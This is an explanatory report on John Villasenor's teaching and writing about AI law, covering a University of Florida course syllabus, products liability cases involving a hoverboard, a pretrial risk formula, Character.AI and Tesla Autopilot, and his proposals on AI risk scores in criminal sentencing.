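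He also used the 2025 class to try out a textbook. *Artificial Intelligence Law*, by Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst, describes the book, which grew out of Ohm's 2023 course at Georgetown and relies mainly on cases, statutes and regulations, with less theory. The institute had hoped it would be ready by spring 2026. That May, the three professors announced that Foundation Press would publish it, and they planned to finish it over the summer so that other law schools could adopt it in the fall.

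Engineering students have no comparable course with a named instructor. Engineering 182EW comes closest, judging by its description, since it covers driverless cars, AI, and the legal and regulatory frameworks that affect a product's design. Technology and Law may well have covered liability too, but the institute published only its title and enrollment. In Ethics for Computer Science, students consider responsibility and accountability as ethical questions, and none of the ten weekly topics is about who must pay when a system injures someone.

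Villasenor's 2014 paper on driverless cars makes him an obvious person to fill that gap. His policy students may have discussed liability when they covered autonomous vehicles, but neither the student reviews nor the catalog descriptions of his UCLA courses mention it. He has also co-taught an AI law course in Florida.

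## What Villasenor teaches and argues about AI liability and regulation

The fullest public record of Villasenor's teaching on AI law comes from "AI, Technology, and the Law," a three-credit course he taught with Jane Bambauer at the University of Florida's law school in fall 2024. Bambauer, a professor there, had spoken on the panel he moderated at the institute's first symposium. The reading list is joint work, so it is unclear which readings he chose.

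*AI, Technology, and the Law* (Bambauer and Villasenor, 2024) is the syllabus for a 13-week course that aimed to teach students to explain in everyday language how large language models and machine learning work. Students also had to learn to spot legal risks for AI companies, describe how AI regulation had developed abroad and might develop in the United States, and explain where AI makes existing law uncertain. Most weeks covered a different field, such as privacy, antitrust or contracts.

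Each student took part in one of five debates. The professors assigned the topics and the sides, so students might have to defend a position they disagreed with. Teams of three or four gave a four-minute opening and a three-minute rebuttal without slides, and everyone on a team received the same grade. The debate counted for 20 percent of the course grade, closed-book quizzes for another 20 and class participation for 10.

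The other half of the grade came from an analysis memo of 2,500 to 3,500 words. Students could start from a court case, an agency's action, a law or bill, or an AI application that existing law did not clearly cover, as long as the application was in use or nearly ready ("no sci fi, please!"). They had to analyze a legal ambiguity, a policy problem or an unexpected consequence, not just summarize a case or statute.

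### Writing with AI

The law school's honor code bans AI from assessed work unless a professor expressly allows it. Bambauer and Villasenor let students use ChatGPT and similar tools to write the memo, but held them "solely and fully responsible" for what they turned in, including any invented citations. Villasenor holds companies to much the same standard when their AI products injure people.

He took the argument much further in *AI has rendered traditional writing skills obsolete. Education needs to adapt* (Brookings, 2025), where he mentioned that he teaches undergraduate writing classes at UCLA. He argued that most students will go on to write things like progress reports, cover letters and user manuals, which AI can produce with modest supervision. He wanted schools to replace bans on AI with rules for using it responsibly, and to teach students to check the facts in AI's writing and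 judge its clarity, organization and logic. He also welcomed AI as a way for people without years of expensive education to produce good writing.

Villasenor made an exception for lawyers, who he said would still need to write well themselves. The Florida students were training for law, one of the few professions in which he said AI adds to a writer's skill without fully replacing it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described research that supports the opposite approach. According to this research, unassisted writing is valuable because it is difficult, and it builds working memory, planning and the ability to examine one's own thinking. Villasenor had called such arguments valid but predicted that people would choose the efficiency of AI anyway, as they had chosen the keyboard despite the case for good penmanship. His prediction may be right, but it doesn't settle what schools should do.

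He also argued that people can judge writing without being good writers, just as they can recognize a skilled pianist without playing the piano. The comparison works better for style than for legal reasoning, because finding a gap in an argument takes much the same skill as building an argument. The Florida course did test students without AI in the closed-book quizzes.

### A week on accidental harm

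The third week of the course covered accidents that cause physical harm. For Tuesday's class, students read two court decisions about products liability and skimmed the complaint in a third case.

Under strict liability, a company that sells a dangerously defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company took every possible care. Some defects affect a single unit. In his 2014 Brookings paper *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, Villasenor imagined a manufacturer that accidentally ships one car with unfinished braking software. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every car has it. Courts often look for one with a risk-utility test, asking whether another design would have reduced the danger without making the product less useful or needlessly expensive.

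The first case was about who counts as a seller. Kisha Loomis bought a $370 hoverboard through Amazon in November 2015 and gave it to her son. On New Year's Eve he plugged it in to charge in her bedroom. It caught fire, and she burned her hand and foot fighting the flames. The seller was a third party called TurnUpUp, which had not used Amazon's warehouses, and the company that shipped the hoverboard never appeared in court. Loomis sued Amazon, which replied that it had neither made nor sold the product.

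In *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial court ruling for Amazon. The judges considered whether Amazon could press sellers to offer safer products, might be the only company an injured buyer could reach, and could share the cost with its sellers. Amazon controlled the listings, handled payments and messages between buyer and seller, and took $55.50 from this sale. It had removed all third-party hoverboard listings in December 2015, after finding 17 reports of fire or smoke.

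The court rejected Amazon's argument that it merely provided a service, according to Justia's summary of *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*. It sent the case back without finding Amazon liable, and Loomis still had to prove her claim.

The case did not involve AI, but an online store that offers other companies' AI products could face the same question. Courts outside California may answer it differently. Goldman objected in *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn't Fulfill* that the court's reasoning would cover every online marketplace. He noted that another hoverboard case against Amazon came out differently under Illinois law, under which the test is control over the product rather than the purchase.

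The second decision was about whether an algorithm is a product. A New Jersey court released a man before trial, and days later he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. The state's courts used the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates whether a defendant will flee or endanger others. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the formula, claiming it was defective.

Rodgers lost in the Third Circuit in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). Both sides agreed that a product is a physical item sold commercially, or something that people distribute and use in a similar way. The judges found that the formula was not a product for two reasons. Nobody distributed it commercially, which Rodgers did not contest, and it was not a physical item or anything like one. They also agreed with the trial court that information and ideas are not products, and that holding people strictly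 liable for spreading ideas would raise free speech problems.

The decision leaves many questions unresolved. The judges were predicting how New Jersey's highest court would interpret a New Jersey statute, and their opinion does not bind later courts. Commercial software may also differ from a formula designed for public agencies.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, reached a different result in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. Conway let the products liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as a missing age check, rather than ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her reasoning. Neither ruling resolves how courts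 should treat an AI system whose harm comes mainly from what it tells people.

The third case, *Umeda v. Tesla*, concerned a car, which is plainly a product. In April 2018 a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, struck and killed Yoshihiro Umeda, 44, who was with a group of motorcyclists stopped behind a van on a Japanese expressway. The driver had fallen asleep and the car had "suddenly accelerated," according to the lawsuit, as reported in the Daily Mail's *Tesla is sued by family of man who was killed by car* (2020). Umeda's widow and daughter alleged that Autopilot failed to recognize the group, notice that the driver was asleep or brake automatically, according to Law360's *Tesla Ruling Leaves Self-Driving Liability Questions Open* (2020).

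The family's claims in *Umeda et al v. Tesla Inc* (Northern District of California, 2020) included design defect, failure to warn and negligence. A student could apply the risk-utility test by asking whether Tesla could have added a better check on the driver's attention at a reasonable cost. Villasenor described a similar dispute in 2014. In his example, a driver takes control too late, and the injured person argues that the car should have given more warning. The manufacturer replies that this would require very costly sensors and gain almost no time.

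In Umeda's case, American courts never decided whether Autopilot was defective. Tesla argued that the case belonged in Japan, and the trial court dismissed it on condition that Tesla agree to be sued there. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2022, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Keeps Japanese Pedestrian-Death Case Out of U.S. Court* (2022) reported. The students read only the complaint, so they saw the family's allegations but not Tesla's defense.

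### Villasenor's case for existing law

The Florida reading list includes a short patent article by Villasenor and his written statement to a 2023 Senate hearing on AI and patents, but nothing by him on liability. He set out his position on liability in two papers he wrote for Brookings before the institute opened.

In the 2014 paper, Villasenor argued that companies could start selling driverless cars before every question of liability was settled, because courts had spent half a century applying products liability to new technologies and had generally done it well. He disagreed with commentators who expected lawsuits to delay the cars or even prevent their sale. He also thought the threat of lawsuits would give manufacturers a strong reason to make the cars safe.

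Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had suggested that Congress consider overriding state liability rules that conflicted with a federal system of regulation. Villasenor called this a mistake, because the federal government would have to guess the right standards and would impose its errors on every state. He did want state laws to protect a carmaker when another company later converts its ordinary car into a driverless one. Despite his confidence in lawsuits, he also thought the country would eventually need federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles, though he did not want sales to wait for them.

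He turned to AI more generally in *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, which Brookings published in October 2019. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law, and Policy includes the paper on its *ITLP Projects* page, but the paper came out three months before the institute launched.

The paper deals mainly with products that change after a company sells them. Villasenor's example is a program that looks for abnormalities in MRI scans and learns from the scans it reads. After thousands of scans, it has become better at finding some abnormalities but much worse at finding others. An injured patient could claim a design defect, arguing that the designers should have built the program to learn without that trade-off.

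Villasenor rejected the defense the company would probably raise, that the flaw did not exist when it sold the program. The company knew the program would change, advertised its ability to learn and set the price accordingly. If the company profits from the learning, he argued, it should also pay when the learning goes wrong, even in a way it could not have foreseen.

He was nearly as strict about other excuses. A company should anticipate the data its system will receive in normal use, so it usually can't blame bad data. Sabotage might be an exception, but not if the company should have expected it and protected the system. Users are responsible for clearly inappropriate uses, but not for harmful changes to the system caused by ordinary use. If several companies contributed to a system, courts would have to divide the blame using technical evidence and the companies' contracts.

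Villasenor thought that courts could manage all this without "a whole new set of laws," though they would need to adapt the risk-utility test to consider the choices open to the system when it updated itself, as well as those its human designers had made. To keep the law consistent across states, he suggested that the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, write model principles. Sharkey (2024) was similarly optimistic in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote that few approaches to AI harms hold as much promise as products liability.

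His 2014 paper gives a reason for doubt, however. He explained that the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of products liability ties design defects to "foreseeable risks," which makes the rule closer to negligence, and he expected more courts to adopt it. Under that rule, a company could argue that nobody could have foreseen how its system would change. The best reply is that the company could foresee harmful changes in general, even if it could not predict the particular one. If a court rejected that reply, Villasenor's position would require a change in the law.

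### Proving that an AI system is defective

Even a favorable rule does little for injured people who can't prove their case. The law firm Jones Day pointed out in *Mitigating Product Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that programmers often don't know exactly how their AI will learn or reach decisions. This may make it hard to find out what went wrong after an injury and who should pay. The firm still expected traditional law to work with modest changes.

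Others have been less confident. Webb (2017) criticized the existing tests for defects as applied to autonomous vehicles and proposed a new one. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that it is often hard to prove that software caused a physical injury, and that lawyers have struggled to define how careful a software developer must be.

Strict liability solves part of this problem. As Villasenor explained, the injured person does not have to show where in the design or manufacturing process the defect arose. But they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

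In the MRI example, an expert could run the program on old scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with those of an earlier version. This might reveal the flaw even if no one understood how the program works, but only if the company had kept a copy of the version that read the patient's scan. In his 2019 paper, Villasenor does not propose requiring companies to keep one.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes a more radical solution. He compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that anyone who does them must pay for the harm even if they were careful. Under such a rule, an injured person would have to prove that the AI caused the harm but would not need to find a defect. This deals with opaque systems better than Villasenor's approach does. It would also make careful developers pay for accidents they could not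 have prevented, which might discourage some of the innovation Villasenor wants the law to encourage.

### Risk scores in criminal sentencing

Villasenor did call for record-keeping when he wrote about criminal courts. The main case on the subject is *State v. Loomis*, which Florida students read in the fifth week. It is unrelated to the Loomis case about a hoverboard.

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials assessed him with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a person is to commit another crime. It rated him high risk. The judge cited that rating as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to several years in prison.

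The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures, because he could not challenge the program's scientific validity. He also objected that it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, finding that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

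Villasenor and Virginia Foggo, a research associate at UCLA's law school, criticized this reasoning in Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*. They asked why courts should use a score at all if they may use it only when it makes no difference to the sentence, and argued that a court can't dismiss the due process question if the score might make a difference. They contrasted the decision with a Kansas case in which an appeals court threw out John Walls's sentence because he had seen only a summary of his risk assessment and could not check the details for mistakes.

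In *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) looked ahead to risk assessment programs that learn. As far as they knew, such programs were not yet in wide use, and COMPAS did not appear to be one. A program that learns could give two people with identical records different scores a few months apart, and it might be impossible to reconstruct how it had scored the first person.

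They therefore proposed saving a copy of the algorithm and its data every time a court uses it. They calculated that 100 pieces of information at 40 bytes each would take 4,000 bytes, and thought that storing the algorithm would be cheap too. They also argued that courts should keep companies from using trade secret law to block access. A defendant's experts could examine the system under a protective order, which would keep the information confidential. Villasenor later recommended the same kind of order to Congress for lawsuits over AI products.

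Many criminal defendants could not afford this kind of inspection, which in patent cases can require a separate room and an offline computer for weeks or months. Villasenor and Foggo suggested that civil rights groups pay, since one successful challenge could help everyone the same system had scored. A defendant's access to the evidence would then depend on a group's budget and priorities.

Finally, Villasenor and Foggo wanted a record of inputs and scores for large numbers of defendants, to show whether the system was treating similar people differently over time. Richard Re, who soon became Villasenor's co-director at the institute, pointed out that courts dislike making special rules for technology and that human assessors had always been inconsistent. Villasenor and Foggo replied that digital records make inconsistency much easier to find, and that courts should not ignore glaring examples.

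They also considered systems too complex for people to understand. They were "cautiously optimistic" about risk assessments in the near future, partly because a court might need to understand only the part of a system relevant to a particular complaint. Other software might help analyze the rest. This answer is reasonable for a program with a few dozen inputs but weaker for a large language model.

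In these proposals, Villasenor asked for safeguards before anyone had shown that a particular score was wrong. The need for them has grown. In *AI in the Criminal Courts*, MacKenzie and Wallace (2026) wrote that the use of AI was already settled in practice and that the remaining question was how to use it responsibly.

### European and state rules

The Florida course covered European and state AI legislation in its twelfth week. Students read the data analysis company Palantir's introduction to the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. They also read a law firm's guide to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, and a news story in which Apple blamed EU rules for delaying its AI features in Europe. The readings did not include the text of the AI Act, and two of the three came from a company or dealt with a company's complaint.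 The Act is a much larger part of Andrew Selbst's course at UCLA.

For the next class, Bambauer and Villasenor asked students to browse a database of AI bills in state legislatures and prepare to describe one that interested them, whether they thought it was good or bad policy.

The last week combined free speech with AI governance. One reading was an article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that making companies legally responsible for what other people do also gives those companies a reason to control those people. An AI company liable for its users' actions might monitor users more closely or refuse lawful requests. Villasenor's two papers on products liability do not address that risk.
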